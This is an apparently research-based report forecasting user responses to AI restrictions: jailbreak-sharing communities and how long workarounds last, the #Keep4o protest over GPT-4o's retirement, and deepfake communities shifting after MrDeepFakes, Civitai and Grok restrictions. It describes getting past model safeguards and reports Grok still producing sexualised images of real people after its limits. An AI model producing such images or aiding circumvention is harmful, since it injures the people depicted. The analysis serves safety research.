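The share of users who got around the ban is c. The effect on those who lost access was 8.7% if nobody got around it and 17.4% if half did. Because both c and this effect are unknown, a forecaster cannot calculate c from the fall in productivity. Developers who had never used ChatGPT would also have diluted the measured effect.

The Italian case is more useful for predicting timing. Everyone faced the same obstacle on the same day, so one guide could help them all, and people began looking for a solution as soon as they returned to work. Most had done nothing wrong and may have felt little reluctance to get around the block. A developer that excludes a whole country should expect a similar rush in the first week. A user whose account was closed faces a more individual problem, and a VPN alone will not help a teenager pass an age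 check that requires identification.

### Groups that share jailbreaks

Users who meet a refusal still have their accounts, so they can look for a jailbreak without replacing anything. Many jailbreaks spread through online groups. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced families of similar jailbreak prompts, which generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached ordinary websites an average of 23 days later.

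After September 2023, more jailbreak prompts appeared on websites that collected prompts. Some people had begun to offer a prompt and a model together as a service, while the online groups did more of the promotion. The groups became less necessary because a visitor could use a jailbreak without joining one or knowing who wrote the prompt.

Some groups seem to have kept their discoveries to themselves. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers suspect from members' comments that the delay was intentional. Secrecy would make sense, because a developer can more easily block a public prompt.

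The best-known public group was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had over 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. People took part in different ways. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a discussion there in which one user posted a photo of a woman and asked for a sexualised version, and another supplied it, so the first user didn't need to use a jailbreak. PiunikaWeb also mentions researchers who see jailbreaking as a way to find weaknesses in AI safeguards.

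Membership figures are a poor guide to how many people used jailbreaks, because they include people who joined and never returned and leave out those who read without joining. At r/GreatAwakening, about one person had posted in the previous six months for every three subscribers. The same ratio would give r/ChatGPTJailbreak nearly 80,000 recent posters, but the true number was probably much lower, because people could copy a prompt without writing anything. Such silent readers may be most of a jailbreak group's users, though they matter little to a discussion forum. There appear to be no public figures on how long members stayed active.

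Reddit said the group had broken its rule against interfering with the site, and members said they had received no warning. PiunikaWeb wrote the same day that former members were filling Discord servers and moving prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. It gave no numbers, and no later count seems to exist.

Earlier bans suggest that only a minority of members regrouped in any one place. r/Incels had two weeks' notice, and at most 13% of its recent posters reached the main new site. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had no notice, but its members could choose among existing Discord servers. This forecast is about whether the group will re-form, not whether its members will stop jailbreaking. Anyone who had saved a working prompt could keep using it after the ban, just as r/deepfakes members could keep using software they had already downloaded.

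The ban may have done more to slow the spread of new jailbreaks. Discussion on Discord is harder for outsiders to find, and in 2023 prompts that started there took longer to reach other platforms. X also changed its terms to prohibit jailbreaking from January 2026, leaving one less place to share prompts openly. But prompt-collecting websites could offset some of this slowdown, so a forecaster should not treat the closure of a large group as a measure of how many people will stop jailbreaking.

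### Counting people and estimating how long a workaround lasts

A banned member of a social platform usually returns for an audience that can recognise them, whereas a jailbreak user wants an answer that nobody else has to see. This difference affects which users researchers can see and what ends the workaround.

| | New account on a social platform | Shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What the person regains | An audience | A private output |
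| Who might notice | Other members and the platform | Mainly the developer |
| How many people it helps | Usually one | Anyone who copies it |
| What ends it | Another ban | A change to the model or its filters |

On Wikipedia, 32% of the new accounts stayed active longer than the accounts they replaced. The people behind these accounts swore slightly less than before and chose usernames less like their old ones, but they returned to the same pages even more often than the unsuccessful evaders did, which gave moderators a pattern to look for. When Niverthi and colleagues gave a program a known evader and about 50 possible earlier accounts, it placed the right one among its top five guesses 99% of the time. AI developers could similarly compare a new account's requests with those of earlier accounts, but they would have to search far more accounts, and outsiders could not help.

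The people who publish jailbreaks may be a tiny fraction of those who use them. Suppose ten people each publish a working prompt and 5,000 others copy one. A researcher who studies the posts will find only the ten. If the developer closes those ten accounts, the other 5,000 can carry on, but fixing the underlying weaknesses would stop everyone until someone finds another workaround.

How much protection a restriction gives over time depends on how long each workaround lasts and how long people take to replace it:

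share of time with access = L / (L + G)

L is the number of days a workaround lasts, and G is the number of days from then until the next one. With the Wikipedia medians of 3.5 days for L and 4.8 days for G, evaders would have a working account about 42% of the time. This figure is rough because it uses medians instead of averages and assumes that every round resembles the first. It also applies only to evaders whom moderators caught.

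Platforms ban individual accounts on different days, so at any moment some evaders would be active and others not. People who rely on the same jailbreak, however, gain and lose access together. A developer that checks the day after a fix may conclude that almost nobody gets around the restriction, but could find many people doing so a week later. Counts over several months would be more reliable.

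The size of a group affects both numbers. Publishing a jailbreak probably shortens the time it works, because the developer can see it too. But a larger group has more people looking for a replacement, which shortens the wait for the next one. Closing the group could therefore make each jailbreak last longer and new ones rarer, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. For an open-weight model, L has no natural limit, because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

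Trying a jailbreak takes less effort than replacing a banned account, so a larger share of affected users will probably try one. Some people in Kireyev's logs kept repeating a refused request, which is consistent with this, although it doesn't show that they succeeded. The most useful figure would be the share of people who are refused and then get the same material from the same model within, say, a month. Developers could estimate this from their own logs. Without it, a forecaster can predict that workarounds will appear within days and that heavy users will be the most likely to seek them, but has no sound basis for a single percentage.

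## Predicting organised protest and harassment

Users who lose something to a restriction can also pressure the developer to restore it. A company planning one needs to know whether to expect a few days of angry posts, a campaign lasting months or threats against its staff. Research on brigading is of limited help in forecasting this, because most of the attacks it describes had nothing to do with a ban.

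### Retaliation after the r/fatpeoplehate ban

Saleem and Ruths (2018), in *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community*, followed members of r/fatpeoplehate for two months before and two months after Reddit closed it on 10 June 2015. They selected the 13,916 people who had commented there more than in any other subreddit and compared them with an equal number of other Reddit users.

Members created at least 99 replacement subreddits. Reddit banned most of them, and the rest attracted few visitors. Other members went to existing subreddits about weight. The moderators of r/fatlogic, which also mocked overweight people, could not keep up with the new posts and closed it to outsiders for a few days. They also feared that Reddit would mistake it for the banned group's new home. At r/fatpeoplestories, comments, downvotes and deletions rose sharply, then soon returned to normal.

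Comments jumped similarly at r/loseit, where people encourage one another to lose weight. This jump comes closest to brigading, because r/fatpeoplehate had ridiculed people like r/loseit's members, but some of the extra comments came from regular members discussing the ban. Many of the newcomers at r/fatlogic were probably looking for somewhere to carry on as before rather than for someone to attack.

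Saleem and Ruths conclude that Reddit's staff and volunteer moderators neutralised these counter-actions within one or two days. After the ban, about 1.75 times as many r/fatpeoplehate members as comparison users stopped commenting on Reddit. Some abuse still spread to other subreddits. In hand-checked samples of 100 downvoted comments by members, the number resembling r/fatpeoplehate's usual content rose from 13 before the ban to 25 after. Because members were commenting less, the total amount of abuse may not have doubled. If their downvoted comments fell by half, the amount of abuse among them would have stayed about the same.

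### Attacks that did not follow a ban

Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, looked for attacks across all of Reddit, whatever their cause. From 40 months of data, they collected 137,113 cases in which a post in one subreddit linked to a post in another. They then compared how many comments members of the linking subreddit left on the linked post in the 12 hours before and after the link appeared. Such comments rose by a factor of 1.6 on similar posts that nobody had linked to, so the researchers treated any larger rise as a mobilisation and found 22,075 mobilisations.

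To identify hostile mobilisations, they had people rate the tone of 1,020 linking posts and trained a program on the ratings. The program, which was about 80% accurate, found 1,809, or about 45 a month across 36,000 communities. Fewer than 1% of the communities started 74% of them. Very active members usually posted the link, but the people who followed it were less active in their own subreddit than similar members who stayed out of the conflict.

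In the month after the attacks, members who had been present in the targeted discussion became less active in their own subreddit, while the attackers became more active there.

Kumar and colleagues identified attacks by their hostile links and did not record whether a ban had provoked any of them. Their results are still useful as a baseline because they show that some attacks happen every month anyway, so a researcher who finds one shortly after a ban can't assume that the ban caused it. Because a few communities start most of the attacks, a group's past behaviour is probably a good guide to whether it will retaliate.

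Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, studied raids from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. A raid often began with a link to a target and the words "you know what to do". The researchers looked for signs of raids in the comments on 19,568 YouTube videos that /pol/ users had linked to. For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the /pol/ discussion was still active. A news event could also draw people to both sites at once, so 14% is not the share of videos that users raided. The more closely the timing of the YouTube comments matched that of the /pol/ posts, the more hateful comments a video tended to receive. Videos with closely matching timing also shared more commenters with other videos, as they would if the same raiders visited several.

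One /pol/ campaign did respond to moderation. In September 2016 Google announced a program for detecting online abuse, and users in a /pol/ thread proposed confusing it by replacing racial slurs with company names. The word "google" rose to over five times its usual rate on /pol/ that day, but the increase ended within four days. The campaign barely reached Twitter. On its busiest day there, its most popular hashtag appeared in five of about three million sampled tweets.

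| Event | What set it off | Reaction to a ban? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surges into weight-related subreddits, 2015 | Closure of r/fatpeoplehate | Yes | One or two days |
| Hostile mobilisations on Reddit, 2014–2017 | A hostile link to another subreddit | Not recorded | Measured over 12 hours |
| Raids on YouTube videos, 2016 | A link on /pol/ | No | About as long as the /pol/ thread |
| "Operation Google", 2016 | Announcement of a moderation tool | No, but a reaction to planned moderation | About four days |

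Operation Google is closer to a protest against new AI refusals than to retaliation for a ban, because nobody had lost an account or a meeting place. It suggests that a hostile community can organise within hours but may lose interest within a week.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

The best-documented protest against a model restriction lasted much longer. It was over GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI gave no notice, and the older models disappeared from each consumer account as soon as it received GPT-5. Wu notes that during the launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

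Complaints spread immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes by a user who had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression. Ticong reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025) that complaints quickly filled a Reddit question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The day after the removal, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. He added that OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August it was available again to all paying customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported Altman's promise to give "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

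The dispute widened in September. Customers could still select GPT-4o, but ChatGPT could now switch to another model partway through a conversation if the topic was sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this publicly on 27 September. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it in the conversations that mattered most to them.

OpenAI later invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, a model it presented as warmer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes within hours. Most replies were sharply critical, and many were about safety controls.

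On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure seems to include free accounts, which could not select the model, so the share among paying customers was probably higher. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people, since it amounts to 100,000 for every 100 million daily users.

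Posts under #Keep4o increased rapidly after the announcement. Around the retirement, they reached their highest level in the eight months Wu studied, but OpenAI still retired the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still use it through the API. On 17 February, however, OpenAI withdrew the regularly updated version from the API. The most recent fixed version still available there dates from November 2024.

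### What the protesters wrote

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published under #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or other tasks.

Lai also tested whether people who wrote about losing a choice were more likely to write about rights, consent or fair treatment. Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in language about grief and betrayal. Rights-based protest appeared in 51.6% of posts with coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed".

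The 51.6% figure comes from only 31 posts, 16 of which used rights language. Even if 31 different people wrote them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Those posts also account for the entire difference in rights language between posts that mentioned lost choice and posts that did not. Lai's percentages imply that about 83 posts mentioned lost choice. Excluding the 31 coercive ones, seven of the remaining 52 (13%) used rights language, a slightly lower rate than among posts that did not mention choice.

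The safest conclusion is that people who describe a change as forced on them often talk about their rights too. This fits reactance but doesn't show that losing the choice caused the protest, because an angry person may use both kinds of language.

Wu's study covers 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts using written definitions. It marked 57,419 as clear enough to classify and assigned each at most one main theme. The most common theme was OpenAI's handling of the dispute (15.30%), followed by experiences with GPT-4o (14.89%). Only 1,331 posts (2.32%) were mainly about alternatives, including rival models and continued use through the API.

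Users made a specific demand in 27,560 posts. In 46% of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about 21%, they objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the rerouting of conversations. They asked for compensation or a similar remedy in just 1%. Many posts included more than one demand, and in only 19% did users ask for access and nothing else. Bringing back a model may therefore satisfy only some of the people protesting its removal.

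These percentages are provisional. Wu has published an early check of how the model classified people's reasons, based on 200 posts and one human reader, but has not yet published one for themes or demands. The low figure for alternatives is probably roughly right, since doubling it would still leave it below 5%.

### Why protesters complained instead of leaving

Lai attributes the shortage of posts about leaving to many protesters' belief that their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One protester, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this person, moving to a rival or accepting GPT-5 would mean giving up Rui, so the only way to get him back was to persuade OpenAI to restore GPT-4o.

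People who used GPT-4o mainly for work had less reason to think they couldn't leave, because they could adapt their prompts to a rival model. Some still doubted that switching would be worth the effort. Wu found that in 28% of the posts giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the writer argued that nothing else was equivalent.

By contrast, much of what members of a banned community value is one another's company, which they can have on any site that will accept them. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* measured how much of the discussion in related Voat communities concerned bans, censorship, moving or rebuilding. For r/fatpeoplehate, the share fell from 10.99% in the 90 days before the ban to 1.50% in the 90 days after. The number of such posts and comments still rose, from about 20 to about 700, because total activity grew from 180 to 46,750. Once members had somewhere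 to go, they talked mostly about other things. For r/GreatAwakening, however, the share appears to have risen slightly, from 0.43% to 1.30%.

The Voat percentages aren't directly comparable with those for #Keep4o. The Voat study sampled all the discussion in a community, whereas people added #Keep4o to a post to take part in a campaign. Someone who switched to Google's Gemini in August and liked it had little reason to keep posting about saving GPT-4o.

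Suppose 1,000 people lose access to a model: 700 accept the replacement, 200 leave for a rival and 100 join a campaign. If two of the campaigners write mainly about alternatives, a study of the campaign's hashtag will find that 2% of participants are discussing alternatives, even though twice as many people have left as have protested.

Voice was therefore the main response among people who used the hashtag, but it may not have been among everyone who lost GPT-4o. The headline of Ticong's report mentions subscription cancellations in August 2025, but there appears to be no public count of them. Some people probably combined exit and voice by canceling their subscription, announcing it publicly and waiting to see whether OpenAI would give in.

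### How closely the campaign resembled brigading

| | r/fatpeoplehate's retaliation | #Keep4o |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Other subreddits | OpenAI and its chief executive |
| Tactics | Flooding discussions and opening replacement subreddits | Hashtag posts, petitions and critical replies |
| Identity | An existing group with its own rules | Mostly strangers who gathered around a hashtag |
| Demands | Few that the targets could grant | Restore the model, explain decisions and let users choose |
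| Duration | One or two days | At least eight months |

The clearest difference is the target. Of the 598 posts in Lai's sample that were replies to other accounts, 231 (39%) went to Altman and another 60 to OpenAI's own account.

The tactics overlap more. The 1,300 downvotes on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 session look like vote brigading, but OpenAI had invited comments in a subreddit about its own products, so many unhappy customers could have arrived separately. Researchers could investigate this by adapting Kumar and colleagues' method. They would look for links to the session in other communities, then check whether members of those communities commented more on it than on similar posts. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

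The participants, who may have begun as strangers, came to resemble a community. They posted on 241 of the 243 days in Wu's study, and 3,563 posts objected to insulting or dismissive portrayals of GPT-4o's users or their relationships with it. As in the Reddit conflicts, a small core was especially active. Lai found that ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people took part.

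A forecaster who relied on the r/fatpeoplehate case would have expected #Keep4o to fade within days. It lasted partly because OpenAI could still grant what the protesters wanted, and partly because an AI company can't remove what its customers write on X. Reddit's moderators, by contrast, could delete comments or close a subreddit.

A developer expecting opposition to a model's retirement can probably learn more from social-media users' protests against the platforms themselves than from raids by hostile communities. Lai mentions #DeleteFacebook, #RIPTwitter and the Reddit blackouts, in which users objected to decisions about data, features or access.

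### Evidence of harassment

Harassment means conduct such as threats, personal abuse or repeated unwanted messages to an employee. Petitions, hashtags and critical replies aren't harassment, even when there are thousands of them. Lai quotes one user who told Altman, "This feels cruel, Sam," which is personal but criticises a decision.

Neither Lai nor Wu counted threats or abuse, and public posts would not show what people sent privately. The only specific claim about private threats comes from a weak source, TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), which is an automated summary of a technology show. It says OpenAI employees were receiving threatening messages, many of which appeared to be AI-generated, but it attributes this to someone at a different company and gives no examples or numbers.

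The summary appeared on 10 November 2025, four days after an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon". The post, which he later deleted, could easily have provoked angry messages, but that is not evidence that anyone made threats.

*OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that the company told staff to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, an activist group. This separate incident should not count as evidence either, because the report does not connect him with the GPT-4o protests.

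We therefore have no sound basis for estimating how often protesters threaten staff. Even a very low rate could matter to the employees concerned. If one in 1,000 accounts in Wu's study had sent a threat, that would be about six people. Developers have good reason to protect staff who announce or defend a restriction, but they shouldn't call the whole campaign harassment because a few participants may have made threats.

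### Whether the reversal encouraged more protest

OpenAI gave users good reason to think that protest works when it promised to restore GPT-4o about a day after removing it. Windows Central's *OpenAI Brings Back GPT-4o for Paid Users* commented, "Sometimes internet outrage works." OpenAI later confirmed that it had restored the model after feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers. Replika had also restored erotic role-play for existing customers.

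The larger wave of posts in February 2026 is consistent with users having learned this lesson, but other explanations are also plausible. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, which left time to organise. The hashtag had been gathering supporters for six months, and users had another grievance because their conversations had been rerouted. The loss also looked permanent this time. Wu's figures can't show how much each of these contributed.

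Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini might help show whether users protested GPT-4o's retirement because an earlier protest had succeeded or because they were attached to the model. OpenAI restored access to all three models in August 2025 and later retired them on the same day. Users of the other two had seen the same reversal and received the same notice, but probably fewer of them thought of the model as a companion. If they protested nearly as much in proportion to their numbers, the earlier success would be a likely reason, but if they hardly protested, attachment to GPT-4o would be a better explanation.

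OpenAI gave in to the smaller protest but not the larger one, so the number of posts did not determine the outcome. In August OpenAI had removed the model without warning, and some people needed more time to move their work to another one. By February it could argue that most of them had moved. Altman had also said from the start that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed. The number of people still using a model may therefore predict a protest's chances better than the number of posts.

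The failure in February may have discouraged some users from protesting again. OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026, which could provide an early test of this. But Wu's data end less than three weeks later and include only posts with the #Keep4o hashtag, so they can't show whether users of GPT-5.1 protested less.

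## Testing the comparison on deepfake communities

Most AI users have no community to lose, but people who make and trade sexual deepfakes often do. A deepfake is an image or video made or altered with AI, often to put a real person's face on another body. Like members of a subreddit, people in these communities publish their work, take requests from one another and share technical help. If reactions to deplatforming predict how any AI users respond to model restrictions, they should predict how these communities respond.

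### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepFakes

Reddit banned r/deepfakes in February 2018, when the subreddit was about two months old. Twitter and Discord removed similar groups around the same time. Eight days after Reddit's ban, a privately owned site called MrDeepFakes went online with a forum and a section for sexual videos.

Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, compared activity on the two forums. From January 2020 to August 2021, MrDeepFakes averaged about 725 posts a month, or 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes in its busiest month, January 2018. The comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because news coverage was drawing many curious people to r/deepfakes that month. It also leaves out people who only watched videos on the new site. But members noticed a decline too, and one wrote in August 2018 that after the bans "the community lost a lot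 of its members".

Han, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* that the site grew quickly from 2021, as public interest in sexual deepfakes increased. By November 2023 it hosted about 43,000 videos from 1,880 uploaders, with more than 1.5 billion views. Former r/deepfakes members can't account for much of this growth, since the archived posts came from only about 1,500 accounts. A 2018 prediction that a much smaller community would survive would have been accurate for about three years, but would have greatly underestimated the site's later size.

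On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, even if the images are AI-generated, and requires websites to remove them on request. MrDeepFakes closed a week later. According to a homepage notice reported in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), the site closed because it had permanently lost a "critical service provider" and data, and it would not relaunch. Nobody has shown that the vote caused the provider to withdraw. Kiwi Farms, by contrast, had survived the loss of several providers because its owner kept the data.

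### Estimating what would have happened anyway

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether activity then rose on 4chan and two other sites, which they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors to them. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote, and treated the vote and the closure as one event.

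To allow for growth that was already under way, the researchers used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected forums that stands for what would have happened without the event. Their comparison forums were sections of the same website devoted to other kinds of pornography. For each week, the estimated effect is:

gap = Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)

Y is the number of posts in the deepfake forum, and each X is the number in one comparison forum. The weights, w, are zero or more and add up to 1. A computer chooses the weights that make the weighted mix of comparison forums follow the deepfake forum as closely as possible before the event, then keeps them fixed. If the best mix is 70% of one forum and 30% of another, and those forums later receive 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a week, the prediction for the deepfake forum is 1,300 posts. If it receives 1,900, the gap is 600.

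Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether a gap could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each comparison forum, as if the event had affected that forum instead. They squared the weekly gaps, averaged them, and divided the average after the event by the average before it. For deepfake posts on Website A, this ratio was 79, which means the typical gap became about nine times as large. No comparison forum had a higher ratio.

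| Site and category | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
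| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The p-value is the rank divided by the number of forums, so with ten forums it can't fall below 0.100. The 4chan result is therefore the strongest this test could give, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also dropped the contributor counts for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" because no mix of other categories closely matched those counts before the event.

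### Other explanations for the increases

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. The evidence that activity persisted is stronger than the evidence that it moved from MrDeepFakes.

On Website A, deepfake posting began to rise above the predicted level in mid-March, seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed, so the closure can't explain why the increase began. People may have been preparing for the new law. Website A seems to ignore removal requests and has infrastructure linked to Belize, so it could have appealed to anyone worried about American enforcement. The UK's Online Safety Act is another possible cause, because it required websites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. When the researchers moved the start of the event to that date, the average gap between actual and predicted activity hardly changed,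 at 763 posts and 103 contributors a week. This check confirms that activity rose, but it can't show which event was responsible.

Website B's categories are hard to interpret. The "Fakes" category, for images altered to look like someone else, comes closest to what MrDeepFakes offered, and it did not change significantly. The "AI-generated" category rose, but it covers anything made with AI tools, which could include pictures of invented people. Users may also have stopped labelling their posts "Celebrities" or "Fakes" when the law made those words seem risky.

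4chan was down from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. The synthetic control accounts for the outage only if requests would have recovered at the same rate as the comparison boards. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. MrDeepFakes, by contrast, officially allowed only celebrities, and although it enforced the rule poorly, most of its videos showed famous women. Many of the people making requests on 4chan were therefore probably not looking for a replacement for MrDeepFakes.

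Better AI tools could have raised activity on all three sites. A synthetic control made from other kinds of pornography accounts for changes that affect a whole website, such as a seasonal rise in visitors, but not for a new image generator that mainly helps people make deepfakes. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" in the summer of 2025, during the study period.

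The increase on Website A also seems too large to have come only from former MrDeepFakes uploaders. A gap of 111 newly active contributors a week adds up to about 2,560 over 23 weeks, more than all the people who had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes by November 2023. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because MrDeepFakes may have grown after that date, some of its viewers may have started posting elsewhere, and the study counted anyone who returned after two months' silence as newly active. Even so, some of the new contributors probably had no connection with MrDeepFakes.

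Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not follow individuals, so a migration rate can't be calculated from their results. They also had no figures for how much activity disappeared with MrDeepFakes, so total activity across all sites could have risen or fallen. Matching usernames would help measure migration. Han and colleagues collected about 611,000 public profiles from the MrDeepFakes forum in 2023, and Website A shows its contributors' names. Researchers could count the names that appear on both sites and check how many became active on Website A only after May 2025.

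### How well the case fits the template

Deepfake makers, like the communities that moved after Reddit's bans, want an audience and depend on one another. MrDeepFakes members posted 830 paid requests for videos, and those that gave a price averaged $87.50. About 42% of the forum's threads were requests for technical help or offers of it. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found a similar exchange of skills on another 4chan board. Of 71 named users who began posting their own images during the study, 40 had previously interacted with members who taught others.

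Stigma gives members another reason to stay together. Timmerman and colleagues found that many saw MrDeepFakes as their only safe place to discuss the subject, because they expected any mainstream service to ban them. By 2025 they could also move to Website A, which already had a deepfake section and 2.7 million registered users across the site. In 2018, r/deepfakes members had to wait for someone to build a replacement. This difference fits the earlier finding that communities move more successfully when a destination is ready, although the technology had also improved greatly by 2025.

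The comparison's main weakness is that the 2025 closure removed a forum but left the AI tools available. MrDeepFakes members relied heavily on free, open-source software, and anyone who had installed it could make the same videos the next day. Members lost their audience, their customers and their source of advice. A new refusal by an AI model would take away a tool but leave all three in place. The study therefore supports a forecast that a deepfake community will survive the loss of its main site, but it offers little help in predicting what happens when the community loses its main tool.

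### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's 2025 rule change is closer to a loss of tools. Civitai is a website where people share image models and adapters, small add-on files that let a model reproduce a particular style or person. Training an adapter may take as few as 20 pictures of its subject. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), before the change Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not explicitly prohibit the models used to make them. In May 2025, it removed models of real people altogether.

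Civitai's ban affected many files. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined about 221,000 items on the site before the ban and found that 33,804 of them, or 15%, were adapters for imitating real people. It also cites a news investigation that found people had moved about 5,000 deepfake models to Hugging Face after the ban. This is the clearest figure for displacement after the ban, but it counts files rather than people. A few collectors could have uploaded all 5,000, and thousands of users could then have downloaded them. People who already had an adapter on their own computers did not need to move.

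Medeiros and colleagues looked for signs of displacement in 282,154 comments from 4chan. Mentions of models, adapters and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, a rise they describe as possible displacement from Civitai. In one exchange, a user explained that members had to make new celebrity adapters privately because of the ban. But the data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level to compare with. June's total also covers only 22 days, so if the monthly figures are raw counts, July's would have been about 40% higher than June's even at the same daily rate.

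Some users may instead have turned to "nudify" websites, which produce a fake nude from an ordinary photo. Indicator, an investigative news site, reported that ten leading nudify sites together received over 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. Visits to one of them, Clothoff, had more than doubled from their previous monthly average. The ten-site total gives little sign of a mass migration after MrDeepFakes and Civitai acted, though Clothoff's growth alone could have suggested one. Visit counts also can't show who used the sites or why.

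### Grok's limits on image editing

Of these cases, the restrictions on Grok in January 2026 are the closest to an AI developer making its model refuse something new. Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could ask Grok to edit a photo by replying to a post, and Grok posted the result publicly in the same conversation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made on X during the surge were sexualised, according to The Decoder.

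X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on about 9 January. On 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), X announced that it had blocked all users from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January. Much of the fall therefore came before the announcement, perhaps because of the payment rule or safeguards the company had already introduced.

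People whose requests Grok refused on X could turn to Grok's own app or website. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* reported that the app still made images for people without a subscription. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* found that the website and app could produce far more explicit pictures than Grok on X, including full nudity. Switching to them resembles the way banned communities moved to other subreddits. Nobody appears to have counted how many people switched, or how many went to a rival service.

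Other users may not have needed to move. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) summarises Reuters investigations that found Grok still producing such images after the new limits. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often this happened on X between 19 February and 27 March. They examined 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, drawn from a sample of 2 million public conversations. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 cases where users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the figure to 2.94%.

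The earlier figure of about half and the later figure of 3% aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. AI Forensics counted any picture of a person in minimal clothing, including those where the person wasn't real or hadn't objected. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, and they have no figures from before the limits. Their results do show that a small group was responsible for much of the remaining activity. Of the 839 users involved, 170 made more than one such request, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine users accounted for 20%.

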